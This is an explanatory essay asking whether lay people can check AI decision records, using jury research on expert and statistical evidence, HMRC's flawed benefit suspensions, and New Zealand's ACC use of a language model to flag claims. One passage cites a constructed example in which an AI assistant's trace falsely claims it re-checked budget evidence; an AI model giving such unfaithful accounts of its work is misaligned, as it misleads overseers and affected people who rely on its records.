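# Can lay people evaluate AI decision records and explanations? Evidence from jury research and studies of AI oversight

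## What must a lay person do to check an AI decision, and why look to jurors?

Public agencies increasingly use software, some of it built on AI, to choose whose benefits or claims to review. When the result is wrong, the person it affects is often the first who could notice, but that person usually has no technical training and only a letter or a file to judge from. Jurors have long had a similar task, deciding how much to believe when specialists testify about DNA, medicine or engineering. Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments for decades on how well jurors do this.

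### A benefit stopped after a data match

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, had the Home Office check claimants against records of international flights. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants who seemed to have left the UK and not come back, and wrote to ask them for proof of residence. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% were eligible and that 38% had made fraudulent or incorrect claims, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Both figures are inexact measures of how many suspensions were wrong or right, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, which may have let some ineligible people through, and it also ended payments to people who did not reply, whether or not they had moved abroad.

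One of the eligible claimants was a Belfast woman called Maria in The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025). She flew to Italy for a short holiday and came home through Dublin. The Irish land border has no passport checks, so the Home Office had no record of her journey back. HMRC's letter gave her departure date and destination, and said "we have no record of your return". HMRC asked for three months of bank statements, hospital records and letters from her child's school.

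This was data matching, with no learned AI model, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend. New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), does use a language model to select claims. It runs Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 over medical notes, scans and transcripts of conversations with case managers to find minor-injury claims that ACC might suspend. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reports that the model has flagged more than 2,100 claims since June. In the trial, clinical advisors recommended suspension for 23.5% of the claims the model selected and about 15% of those staff selected. ACC says that the model only flags cases and that people decide. Warren Forster, a lawyer who campaigns for claimants, believes thousands of them may not know that AI played a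 part.

Other agencies are also testing or investing in such tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that chooses Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions. A month earlier, the department said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the US states that have invested in AI to flag problems in food-assistance cases.

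### Records, explanations, errors and misconduct

Maria got a reason letter. The agency could also have sent her a list of factors, such as an outbound flight, a foreign destination and no inbound flight within eight weeks. Or it could have sent a log of the case, showing which databases the software searched, when it searched them, what each search returned and the name of the official who stopped the payment.

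A decision record is whatever an organisation keeps about how it reached a decision, such as the inputs, the output, the rules or model it used, times and human interventions. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search or email, and an agent log is the step-by-step record of what it did. The log, which some papers call a trace, often mixes those steps with the agent's own commentary. An explanation is a statement that tells a reader why a system reached a result. Maria's letter was an explanation, and a list of factors would have been another. An explanation or log is faithful if it matches what the system did. A lay overseer is a person without relevant technical training who must judge whether an AI decision or action was right.

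An error is a wrong result, while misconduct is something that an operator or an agent did and should not have done. Either can occur without the other. Maria's suspension was an error, though the staff who suspended her may well have followed procedure. An official could also read a claimant's medical file without permission and still decide the claim correctly, and no one could detect the intrusion from the result.

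Some faults in the process are hard to see from any single case. HMRC's 2024 pilot used 12 months of travel data, but the 2025 rollout unintentionally used five years. HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun, because the rate of matches had stayed about the same. Mark Toal, a health service worker whom The Detail also interviewed, came under suspicion for a family trip in 2022 that would not have counted under the pilot's 12-month window. He could dispute the trip from what HMRC sent him, but he had no way of learning that the longer window was an accident.

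### What a successful check needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out preconditions for human oversight. To notice a problem, overseers must have the right information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To address the problem, they must be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. The scheme is meant for staff appointed and trained by an organisation. A lay person with a record written by someone else must also work out whether the record is faithful and what a correct one would look like.

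The record has to contain the relevant fact. HMRC's flight data came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who never boarded. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes one woman who lost her payments over a trip to Norway that never took place, and another who had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The data also left out return journeys by ferry, train or land border. HMRC's payroll tax records, held in a different system, show whether a person is still working in the UK and would have cleared many claimants. Staff checked these records first in the pilot, but HMRC then moved the check to the end of the process because it judged the task too complicated for its temporary staff. When it brought back a simpler version of the check, it reinstated 5,327 payments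 automatically.

Faithfulness is a separate requirement, and it does not guarantee a correct decision. HMRC's letter to Maria was faithful, because HMRC really had no record of her return. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of an unfaithful explanation. An AI assistant recommends a restaurant that breaks the user's budget, and the attached trace includes a claim to have re-examined the budget evidence and found it satisfactory. A reader with only the trace would be reassured. In New Zealand, ACC redacted the instructions it gives its model, so an outsider cannot compare any account of the model's task with the task itself.

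The reader then has to understand the record. Travellers to the European Economic Area, probably most of HMRC's cases, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had not tested the letter on anyone or consulted its own customer service specialists. Other records require some understanding of statistics, for instance when they contain match probabilities or likelihood ratios, which express how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another.

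A reader can understand every word of a record and still miss the fault if they don't know what a correct record would look like. Maria had the best possible standard of comparison because she knew where she had been, and she said that a simple look at her payroll records would have settled the matter. But a skipped step leaves no entry in a log, so to see from the log that HMRC had moved that check, she would have had to know that the pilot put it at the start.

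The reader must also be able to act on a doubt. Maria explained the mistake to HMRC but still had to send the documents. Toal spent 45 minutes on the phone, and HMRC wanted boarding passes that he had thrown away years before. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes conditions for an effective overseer, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates as causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The 2025 paper also notes that the role typically goes to domain experts or people trained to spot AI failures. Claimants like Maria and Toal fit these conditions poorly. They know about one case and have very little causal power, because the agency that made the decision also rules on the objection. Legal duties to explain decisions can improve the explanations claimants receive, but a better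 explanation does not by itself give them power over the outcome.

### Measuring detection

Suppose 20 of 100 decision records are flawed. Reader A flags 16 of the flawed records and 64 of the sound ones. Reader B flags 12 flawed records and 8 sound ones.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed records flagged, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Sound records flagged, of 80 | 64 (80%) | 8 (10%) |
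| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 60% |
| Share of all 100 records judged correctly | 32% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | −0.84 | 0.51 |

A catches more flawed records than B, but only one in five of A's flags is right, the same rate A would get by picking records at random. B shows discernment, the ability to rate sound records or evidence above flawed ones. Jury researchers often call this sensitivity. A shows general scepticism, which means trusting everything less, whether sound or flawed. The opposite failing is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. A does better on this, letting through 4 flawed records compared with B's 8, but A also disputes 56 more sound decisions than B does.

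The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. H is the share of flawed records that a reader flags, and F is the share of sound records that the reader flags. The formula for d′ is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a more negative value means the reader rejects records more readily. A plain accuracy score doesn't separate d′ from c. A reader who never flags anything would judge 80 of the 100 records correctly, only four fewer than B, but would miss every flaw.

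Chen and colleagues had five language models audit recommendations like the restaurant one. With the contrary evidence always in view, the models caught at least 99% of the errors, however elaborate the trace. But in the most susceptible model, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the traces grew more detailed. We can infer little about people from these rates, but a study that reported only the errors caught would have missed the rejections of correct recommendations.

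Training can also make human readers more suspicious of real material. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which repeated training on the visual faults of AI-generated images left people readier to call any image fake, possibly because the training included no real ones. The single, brief lesson tested in the paper itself did not have that effect. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a briefing on manipulation strategies made people more doubtful of false claims but not of true ones. The gain was small. The chance that a person ranked a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, and the average gap between ratings of true and false claims did not change significantly.

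### Mock juries and Learned Hand's paradox

All of these measures require someone to know which records are flawed. That is seldom possible in real trials, because many cases have no single correct verdict (Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*). Researchers therefore run mock jury studies, experiments in which people read or watch trial evidence and give judgements as jurors would. The experimenter writes the evidence, makes some of it defective and compares the judgements of people who received different versions. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, for example, gave community members a case summary in which the defence expert's work was of either high or low quality, and let some of them hear an opposing expert as well. The mock jurors recognised the difference in quality. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of the defence expert's testimony in both versions, but did not help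 them see the defects in the low-quality version.

A mock juror's vote has no legal consequences, and a written summary leaves out much of what jurors would hear in days of testimony. Studies of real juries provide some of the missing evidence. In a classic survey that Hans cites, the presiding judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of criminal trials, though judges can be wrong too. In fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses, jurors asked experts 257 questions. Under 6% of these concerned credentials or experience, and a third concerned causation. Those jurors were engaging with the substance of the testimony, though they may still have misjudged it.

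The worry behind this research dates back to at least 1901, when Learned Hand, later a celebrated American judge, asked how jurors could choose between two experts whose experience was foreign to their own. Courts call experts because jurors are, in his words, "incompetent for such a task", then ask the same jurors to decide which expert is right. Hans and Saks (2018) add in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that the judge who decides whether jurors may hear an expert usually isn't a scientist either.

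Hand's paradox applies to some AI decisions but not others. It applies fully to an ACC claimant who wants to contest the view that a sprain no longer explains her incapacity, because she needs a medical explanation for the very reason that she cannot make the medical judgement herself. It did not apply to Maria, who knew better than HMRC, the Home Office or any software whether she was living in Belfast. Even where the paradox applies, a reader may not need full expertise. Hans describes a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors. The legal scholar Richard Lempert still judged all but one juror's verdict preference sensible, because a fair decision did not depend on understanding the evidence as a chemist would.

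### Jurors and affected people

Courts are set up to help jurors decide. They try to keep anyone with an interest in the outcome off the jury, and a judge screens the evidence. Lawyers on each side can answer every important claim the other makes. Jurors set aside days or weeks for the case and then discuss it together. In a mock jury study by Hans and others on mitochondrial DNA evidence, jurors with less formal education started with a weaker grasp of the science and gained the most from deliberation.

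These protections can fail together. Hans and Saks describe the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom a Texas jury convicted of murdering his children by arson. The state's experts relied on burn patterns that no one had tested as signs of arson, and the judge let them testify. A month after the conviction, a leading publication in the field summarised tests in which the supposed signs did not distinguish arson from accident. Texas executed him in 2004. A judge's screening can even make matters worse, because people rate expert evidence more highly when they believe a court has vetted it. An assurance that "staff have reviewed your case" might well lead people to trust an AI decision more than they should for the same reason.

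The person who receives an AI decision usually has none of this support. Maria had a month to reply, her payments had already stopped, and no one was there to argue her side or explain how the matching worked. She also had a stake in the outcome, which predictably affects judgement. Hans cites experiments in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that favoured their own view more convincing. A claimant who disputes every unwelcome decision will catch every error against her but also object to every correct decision she dislikes, which is an extreme form of Reader A's pattern. She has little reason to report errors in her favour. Blake notes that the official error rate for American food assistance counts overpayments as well as underpayments.

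However, a claimant can use what she knows about her own life, while jurors may not bring personal knowledge of the facts to a case. Jury research is therefore a better guide to some AI decisions than to others. When checking a record requires understanding statistics, medicine or how a model works, a claimant reading alone is unlikely to do better than mock jurors who had the same material and some help with it. She may make the same mistakes they did, and may fail even where they succeeded. When the decision depends on whether she took a flight to Norway, she already knows the answer, but she can only use it to check the decision if the agency tells her it is relying on the flight.

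## Do jurors understand match probabilities and likelihood ratios?

Most research on how lay people handle probabilities in evidence comes from forensic science, where an expert might tell jurors that a DNA match had a one in a million chance of arising by coincidence. In experiments, people usually give strong evidence more weight than weak evidence, but less weight than probability theory requires, and many accept false statements about what the number means. It is hard to tell how much of this underweighting is due to misunderstanding, because people may also have good reasons to doubt a laboratory's result.

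### Match probabilities, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Suppose police find blood at the scene of a burglary, and a laboratory reports that its DNA matches a suspect's, with a random match probability of 1 in a million. This is the chance that a person picked at random from the population would also match.

A likelihood ratio expresses the same finding by comparing two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence if the blood is the suspect's, divided by the probability of the evidence if the blood is someone else's. If the blood is his, a match is certain, so the top of the fraction is 1. The bottom is the random match probability, 1 in a million, so the likelihood ratio is 1 million. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that the top can be treated as 1 only for characteristics that do not vary within one source, as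 in a good DNA sample from a single person. Two recordings of the same voice always differ a little, so a voice expert has to work out both probabilities.

Neither number is the probability that the blood is the suspect's. That also depends on the other evidence in the case, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%. If 10,001 men could have left the blood and nothing else points to the suspect, the prior odds that it is his are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying these odds by a likelihood ratio of 1 million gives posterior odds of 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

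This calculation assumes that the laboratory never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between samples that do not match. Either coincidence or error could now incriminate an innocent man, and the likelihood ratio becomes

1 ÷ [m + f × (1 − m)]

where m is the random match probability and f is the false-report rate. The result is about 999. The posterior odds fall to about 1 to 10, and the probability to about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. If the laboratory tested all 10,000 other men, it could expect a hundredth of a coincidental match but ten false reports, so the suspect would be one of about eleven men with a reported match.

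| Prior odds | Random match probability | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the blood is the suspect's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1,000,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 to 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |

Once errors are possible, making the match probability a thousand times smaller barely changes the probability that the suspect is the source. Other evidence affects it much more. If that evidence had already given the suspect a 50% chance of being the source, the same imperfect test would leave very little doubt. Yet Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, note that DNA experts routinely give random match probabilities, the chance of a coincidental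 match, but that juries have rarely heard how often laboratories falsely report a match.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe an experienced American prosecutor who made this mistake in conversation with one of them. He reasoned that if a defendant and the culprit share a blood type found in 10% of people, there is a 10% chance that the defendant would have it if he were innocent, and therefore a 90% chance that he is guilty. Their counterexample is a man who owns a briefcase. Even if every lawyer owns one and only a tenth of the population does, he is probably not a lawyer, because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers.

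The size of the fallacy's error depends on the other evidence. In the same blood type example, someone who had put the probability of guilt at 20% should raise that to 71%, well short of the 90% that the fallacy gives. Someone who started at 80% should rise to 98%, so the fallacy understates the case against the defendant. For someone who started at 50%, the fallacy gives almost exactly the right answer.

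A claimant or official can make the same mistake with a software error rate. Suppose an agency says its system wrongly flags only 1% of entitled claimants. Out of 100,000 claimants, 1,000 are not entitled, and the system flags them all. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 who are entitled. Almost half of the people it flags are therefore entitled, but a reader who commits the fallacy would think only 1% of them are.

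The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss a match because many other people would match too. In a city of a million, about 10,000 people have a blood type found in 1% of the population, so the match supposedly shows only that the defendant is one of them. But hardly any of those 10,000 are suspects. With no other evidence, the probability of guilt would be 1 in 10,000, but the match would still have raised it a hundredfold, from 1 in a million.

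Thompson and Schumann tested for both fallacies in two experiments. In the first, 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. Police arrested a suspect who matched the robber's height, weight and clothing, and found the mask and the money in a nearby bin. The students estimated the probability that the suspect was guilty. They then read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair found in the mask, and that this would be true of only 2% of people. When they estimated the probability again, about 13% answered exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy implies, and 12.5% kept their first estimate, as the defence attorney's fallacy implies. The number who gave each answer depended partly on how the expert phrased the 2% figure. The average estimate rose from 25% to 63%, but applying Bayes' rule to each student's first estimate gave an average of 93%.

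Sorting people by their final answer is crude. A student who started at 50% and applied Bayes' rule correctly would also have answered 98%, and one who thought hair comparison was worthless had no reason to change her estimate. But when the researchers asked students to explain their answers of 98%, many gave clearly fallacious reasons, such as that there was only a 2% chance that someone else had committed the robbery.

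In the second experiment, 73 students read about a case in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. A detective notices a neighbour with a bandage and puts the probability of his guilt at 10%. He then learns that the neighbour shares the killer's blood type, which 1 person in 100 has. The students read one argument for each fallacy. About 29% judged the prosecution's argument correct, 68% judged the defence's correct, and only 22% rejected both. Two-thirds said at least once that the detective should not change his estimate, and only 4% ever raised it to 99%. The average answer was 28%, compared with 92% under Bayes' rule. The detective supplied the starting estimate, so this gap cannot be explained by students setting their own too high, as the first result could be.

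Nearly half of the students who had read only the prosecution's argument also thought the detective should keep the estimate at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something wrong with the argument and therefore disregarded the evidence too. If so, people can give good evidence less weight when they hear a bad argument for it than when they hear no argument.

Later estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is vary widely with the method. When researchers infer it from people's estimates before and after the evidence, as in two experiments that Morrison and colleagues review, the rates range from 2% to 17%. When Bali and others showed people a written statement of the fallacy and asked whether it was correct, between 74% and 93% failed to reject it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people agree with such a statement because it sounds like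 the testimony, without noticing that it means something different. The high figures therefore probably overstate how many people would reach the fallacy unaided, but they are more relevant to a reader whose letter or file already contains the fallacious sentence.

*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) looked for a link between the fallacies and verdicts. The study recruited 541 American adults online and gave them a sexual assault case with a DNA or shoeprint match. Almost two-thirds accepted at least one statement of the source probability error, which confuses the random match probability with the chance that someone else left the trace and is closely related to the prosecutor's fallacy. About half accepted the defence attorney's fallacy, and 28% accepted both. Participants still rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, so people's confidence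 is a poor guide to whether they have understood.

Of the participants who accepted only the source probability error, 32% voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy. The fallacies may have influenced these votes. However, participants judged the statements after giving their verdicts, so some may have preferred the statement that suited their verdict.

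### How much weight people give to the number

The review by Morrison and colleagues covers 17 papers whose experiments presented people with numerical likelihood ratios. It sorts the evidence by five indicators of comprehension:

- sensitivity, which here means giving more weight to stronger evidence
- orthodoxy, or changing one's beliefs as much as Bayes' rule requires
- coherence, or avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy
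- consistency, or giving equal weight to equally strong evidence
- ability, or applying what one has learned to a new problem.

Orthodoxy is the most demanding of the three criteria the review examines closely. To measure it, researchers ask for a person's odds before and after the evidence and divide the later odds by the earlier odds. The result is the effective likelihood ratio, the weight the person actually gave the evidence. Someone who moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1 has an effective likelihood ratio of 8, whatever number the expert presented.

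Eleven of the papers examined sensitivity, and with few exceptions people gave more weight to the higher ratio. However, most of these experiments compared only two values, one low and one high. In those with more values, weight did not rise steadily with the ratio. In one by Martire and others, people gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In another, by Ribeiro and others, average belief was about the same for ratios of 5 and 55, and higher but again about the same for ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may treat numbers as either small or large, with the boundary between 100 and 450.

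They formed this hypothesis after looking at the results, and still want it tested. There is also some evidence that people can rank two large numbers when they see them together. In a 2018 experiment by Thompson and others, participants chose the stronger of two statements, and only 18% of those who compared match probabilities wrongly picked 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 million. But a juror or claimant normally sees only one number.

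The results on orthodoxy are much worse. Nine papers examined it, and in all but one the average effective ratio was weaker than the ratio presented, usually by a very large factor. When the presented ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below ten. In the burglary example, a ratio of 1 million would raise the probability that the blood is the suspect's to 99%, but an effective ratio of ten would leave it at 0.1%. The possible exception is a study by Bayer and others, which used mismatched scales for the answers before and after the evidence. Morrison and colleagues could not work out how its effective ratios were calculated. Individuals also differed widely. When an expert describes evidence only in words, as weak support, many people lower their estimate instead of raising it.

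Some of the shortfall comes from how researchers ask the question. Many studies take answers as percentages. A person who starts at 20% and finishes at 99% has an effective ratio of 396, and cannot go higher in whole percentages without claiming certainty. An effective ratio of 1 million is impossible to record on this scale. But the scale's limit does not explain medians below ten, and answers given as odds with no upper limit have also been far too low.

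### Do people allow for laboratory error?

The earliest comparisons with Bayes' rule assumed that the forensic test was error-free. Participants may not have shared that assumption, and anyone who thinks a laboratory could mix up samples should give its report less weight than the random match probability implies. In a 1999 mock jury study by Jason Schklar and Shari Seidman Diamond, which Hans cites, people's prior beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected the weight they gave a DNA match.

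Schklar and Diamond, and later Nance and Morris in two studies, compared people's judgements with a version of Bayes' rule that included the chance of a coincidental match and the chance of a falsely reported one. On average, people still gave the evidence too little weight. But Thompson and colleagues point out that all three studies asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100%, which made it hard to give the evidence too much weight.

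Thompson and colleagues varied the probability of a false report in two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool. When a false report was more likely, participants convicted less often and gave lower estimates of guilt. Overall, their judgements were broadly in line with Bayes' rule, but they gave too much weight to DNA evidence when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match.

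This is the situation in the third row of the table above, where a very small match probability adds almost nothing. If the chance of coincidence is 1 in a trillion but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 100 comparisons, the likelihood ratio is about 100. Someone who hears "trillion" could easily give the match more weight than that, so we can't assume that lay people always undervalue statistical evidence.

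HMRC's flight data had the same kind of weakness, because it included people who never boarded. If a suspension letter had included a tiny probability of confusing one passenger with another, the claimant would have learned very little from it about whether HMRC was right.

### Distrust or misunderstanding?

A low effective likelihood ratio does not prove that people have misunderstood the number, because they may reasonably distrust the forensic evidence. Thompson and Newman tested this possibility in an experiment with 541 adults. The expert gave the strength of the DNA or shoeprint match as 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, or in an equivalent form. Under cross-examination, he conceded that coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence could incriminate an innocent man, and that his figure covered only coincidence. Participants later estimated the chance of each.

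The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much weight each person should have given the match. The appropriate likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance that at least one of the three things would incriminate an innocent man. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the police planted the evidence should never give the match a ratio above 100, even if the expert says 1 million.

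About half of the participants estimated guilt on a 17-step scale, with most steps representing a tenfold change in the odds. After a DNA match, they moved up by about two steps on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of around 100. This was close to the weight that their own fears of error justified. The remaining gap, about a third of a step, was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with people undervaluing the evidence by a factor of up to about seven. These group averages do not show that each person reasoned well. Still, for DNA, distrust can explain most of the difference between the stated number and the weight people gave it.

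Participants thought false matches were more likely with shoeprints than with DNA, but they gave the shoeprint only about one-thirtieth of the weight that their own estimates implied. Thompson and Newman suggest that people also consider how credible a type of evidence seems in general, and that DNA benefits from its reputation in news reports and television dramas. The answer options may also have contributed to the gap. The highest chance of error participants could choose was 1 in 10, so someone who thought shoeprint examiners were wrong half the time could not say so.

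The other participants wrote down how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. Their median effective ratio was 1.5, while their own estimates of error justified a median of 98. Thompson and Newman think the 17-step scale is more accurate, because people find it easier to tick a high value than to come up with one, and most of those asked for odds wrote a one- or two-digit number. Morrison and colleagues doubt this, and suspect that people choose a position on the scale without paying much attention to the figures printed beside it. Until someone settles this, any estimate of how much jurors undervalue evidence depends heavily on how the researchers asked. With both methods, people gave DNA more weight than shoeprints.

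Participants thought a laboratory mistake was less likely when the expert reported a rarer match, even though he had told them that his figure had nothing to do with laboratory mistakes. Their level of distrust therefore came partly from misunderstanding the figure.

Morrison and colleagues describe other reasons a sensible person might appear to undervalue a likelihood ratio. In seven of the papers, researchers asked participants about guilt, although the expert's number concerned only the source of the trace. A juror may accept that the DNA is the defendant's and still doubt that he committed the crime. In a 2025 experiment by Thompson and others, people who had a higher opinion of the expert's testimony also gave it more weight, which may be reasonable.

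Distrust could also explain part of the apparent threshold. A person who believes laboratories err once in 1,000 comparisons should treat ratios of 1 million and 1 billion as practically the same. But she should still give a ratio of 55 about ten times the weight of a ratio of 5, and the participants in Ribeiro's experiment apparently did not. Even if she thought one comparison in ten was wrong, she should give the higher ratio more than twice the weight of the lower one. Distrust also does not explain why most of Thompson and Schumann's students accepted the argument that a blood type shared by 1% of people has very little relevance, since that argument does not mention laboratory error.

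Morrison and colleagues recommend a more direct test for future experiments, which is to ask people what odds they actually believe and then what the odds would be if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's number. If someone answers the second question correctly but believes lower odds, they understand the number and do not fully believe it. Anyone who cannot answer the second question does not understand what the number means.

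## Which ways of presenting numbers help lay people, and which mislead them?

In studies comparing percentages, frequencies, words, charts and spoken explanations, most lay people got the hard questions wrong with every format. The best-supported approach is to count cases within one population, as in "of 1,445 people flagged, 450 had committed fraud". Verbal labels are particularly risky because many people read "weak support" for guilt as support for innocence. Format may matter less in practice than in experiments, since most experiments show people a short excerpt rather than a whole report.

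Martire, in *What is Successful Communication of Scientific Findings?*, sets out four ways to report the same shoeprint comparison:

- a categorical conclusion: the suspect's shoe made the impression
- a verbal label: there is strong support for the proposition that it did
- a random match probability: there is 1 chance in 1,000 of seeing this evidence with a different shoe
- a likelihood ratio: the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect's shoe made the impression.

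The categorical conclusion claims more than any of the others, because it leaves no room for coincidence.

People often react differently to numbers that are mathematically equal. Martire summarises a 2021 experiment by Bali and others in which only 59% of 198 participants passed a test of whether they gave equal weight to equivalent evidence, such as "1 in 1 million" and "0.0001%".

### Percentages, frequencies and imagined matches

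In 2001 the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler tested whether it matters if a DNA match statistic is given as a probability (0.1%) or a frequency (1 in 1,000), and if it refers to the suspect or to a wider group. Mock jurors found the match more convincing when they read that the suspect would have a 0.1% chance of matching if he were not the source than when they read that 1 in 1,000 people in Houston would also match.

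In 2004, Koehler and Laura Macchi tested the explanation that people take coincidence more seriously when they can easily imagine someone else who would match. Mock jurors' judgements fitted this in two experiments with written murder cases. A match probability of 1 in a million suggests about five other matching people in a city of 5 million, but nobody in a village of 500. Most people can work out such numbers when asked. In the experiment by Bali and others, 69% passed a test that involved, for example, estimating how many people in a city of 500,000 would match a profile that 1 person in 1,000 has. But readers might not think of these other people unprompted, and the wording about Houston prompts them to.

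Each wording favours one side. A 0.1% chance that the defendant would match sounds like a 0.1% chance that he is innocent, and confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy. The sentence about Houston encourages the defence attorney's fallacy, because it brings to mind hundreds of possible culprits whom nobody has reason to suspect. Opposing lawyers could therefore each choose the sentence that suits them without saying anything false, and so could an agency writing to a claimant about its own error rate.

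### Natural frequencies

"1 in 1,000 people would match" is a frequency, but it leaves out how many people could have left the blood. Natural frequencies start with everyone in the population and count how many fall into each group. The burglary example used natural frequencies when it counted the suspect as one of about eleven men with a reported match. Readers of such a count do not need to apply Bayes' rule, because the count already includes the prior odds and the laboratory's errors.

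In a study published in 2003, Samuel Lindsey, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 127 law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany to judge two rape cases with DNA evidence. When the file gave probabilities, under 1% of the students and 13% of the professionals correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA. When it gave natural frequencies instead, 44% of the students and 68% of the professionals did. Guilty verdicts were also less common with natural frequencies, falling from 55% to 33% among the students and from 45% to 32% among the professionals. Lay overseers would probably do worse at working out the chance, because the participants had far more legal training than most jurors or claimants.

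A 2017 meta-analysis cited in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* found a much lower success rate. On average, 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Natural frequencies helped, but about three-quarters of people still failed when given them.

The benefit does not always appear. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, about 14.5% of participants gave the right probability of an internet security problem with either format. The researchers attribute this to the wording of their question, "what is the likelihood", which drew answers such as "not likely". Asking how many of the flagged cases are real would have made it clear that the answer should be a number.

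Experience also affects how accurately people reason with numbers. In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, people answered more accurately with frequencies than with probabilities, and more accurately when the figures matched their own reported experience than when they described the average person. A claimant who has never known anyone to commit benefit fraud might therefore struggle with figures showing that it is common, even in a clear format.

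### Verbal scales and the weak-evidence effect

Many forensic organisations recommend using words alongside or instead of numbers. Morrison and colleagues adapt a European guideline's scale, in which each phrase stands for a range of likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio | Verbal label |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | weak support |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support |
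| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support |
| 1 million or more | extremely strong support |

The boundaries are arbitrary, and other scales use different words or ranges. A reader who sees only "strong support" cannot tell that it might mean 1,000 on the expert's scale, or what the alternatives were.

The lowest verbal label misleads people the most. In a 2013 experiment by Martire and others, mock jurors who read a likelihood ratio of 4.5 became slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, as they should have, but those who read the equivalent phrase, "weak or limited" support, became less confident. More than half of participants reacted this way, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. Researchers call this the weak-evidence effect. In a second experiment, weak support for innocence did not have the reverse effect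 of making people think the defendant guiltier.

A reader may think "weak" describes the whole case, or assume that a prosecutor who presents weak evidence has nothing better. Whatever the cause, the reader takes the evidence to mean the opposite of what it does, which is a more serious error than giving it too little weight.

In 2014, Martire and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same weak evidence. One was a cross just right of centre on an unnumbered line with a hypothesis at each end. Morrison and colleagues report the share of participants who showed the effect.

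| Presentation of weak evidence | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Verbal label alone | 64% |
| Cross on a line | 38% |
| Verbal label with the full scale | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13% |

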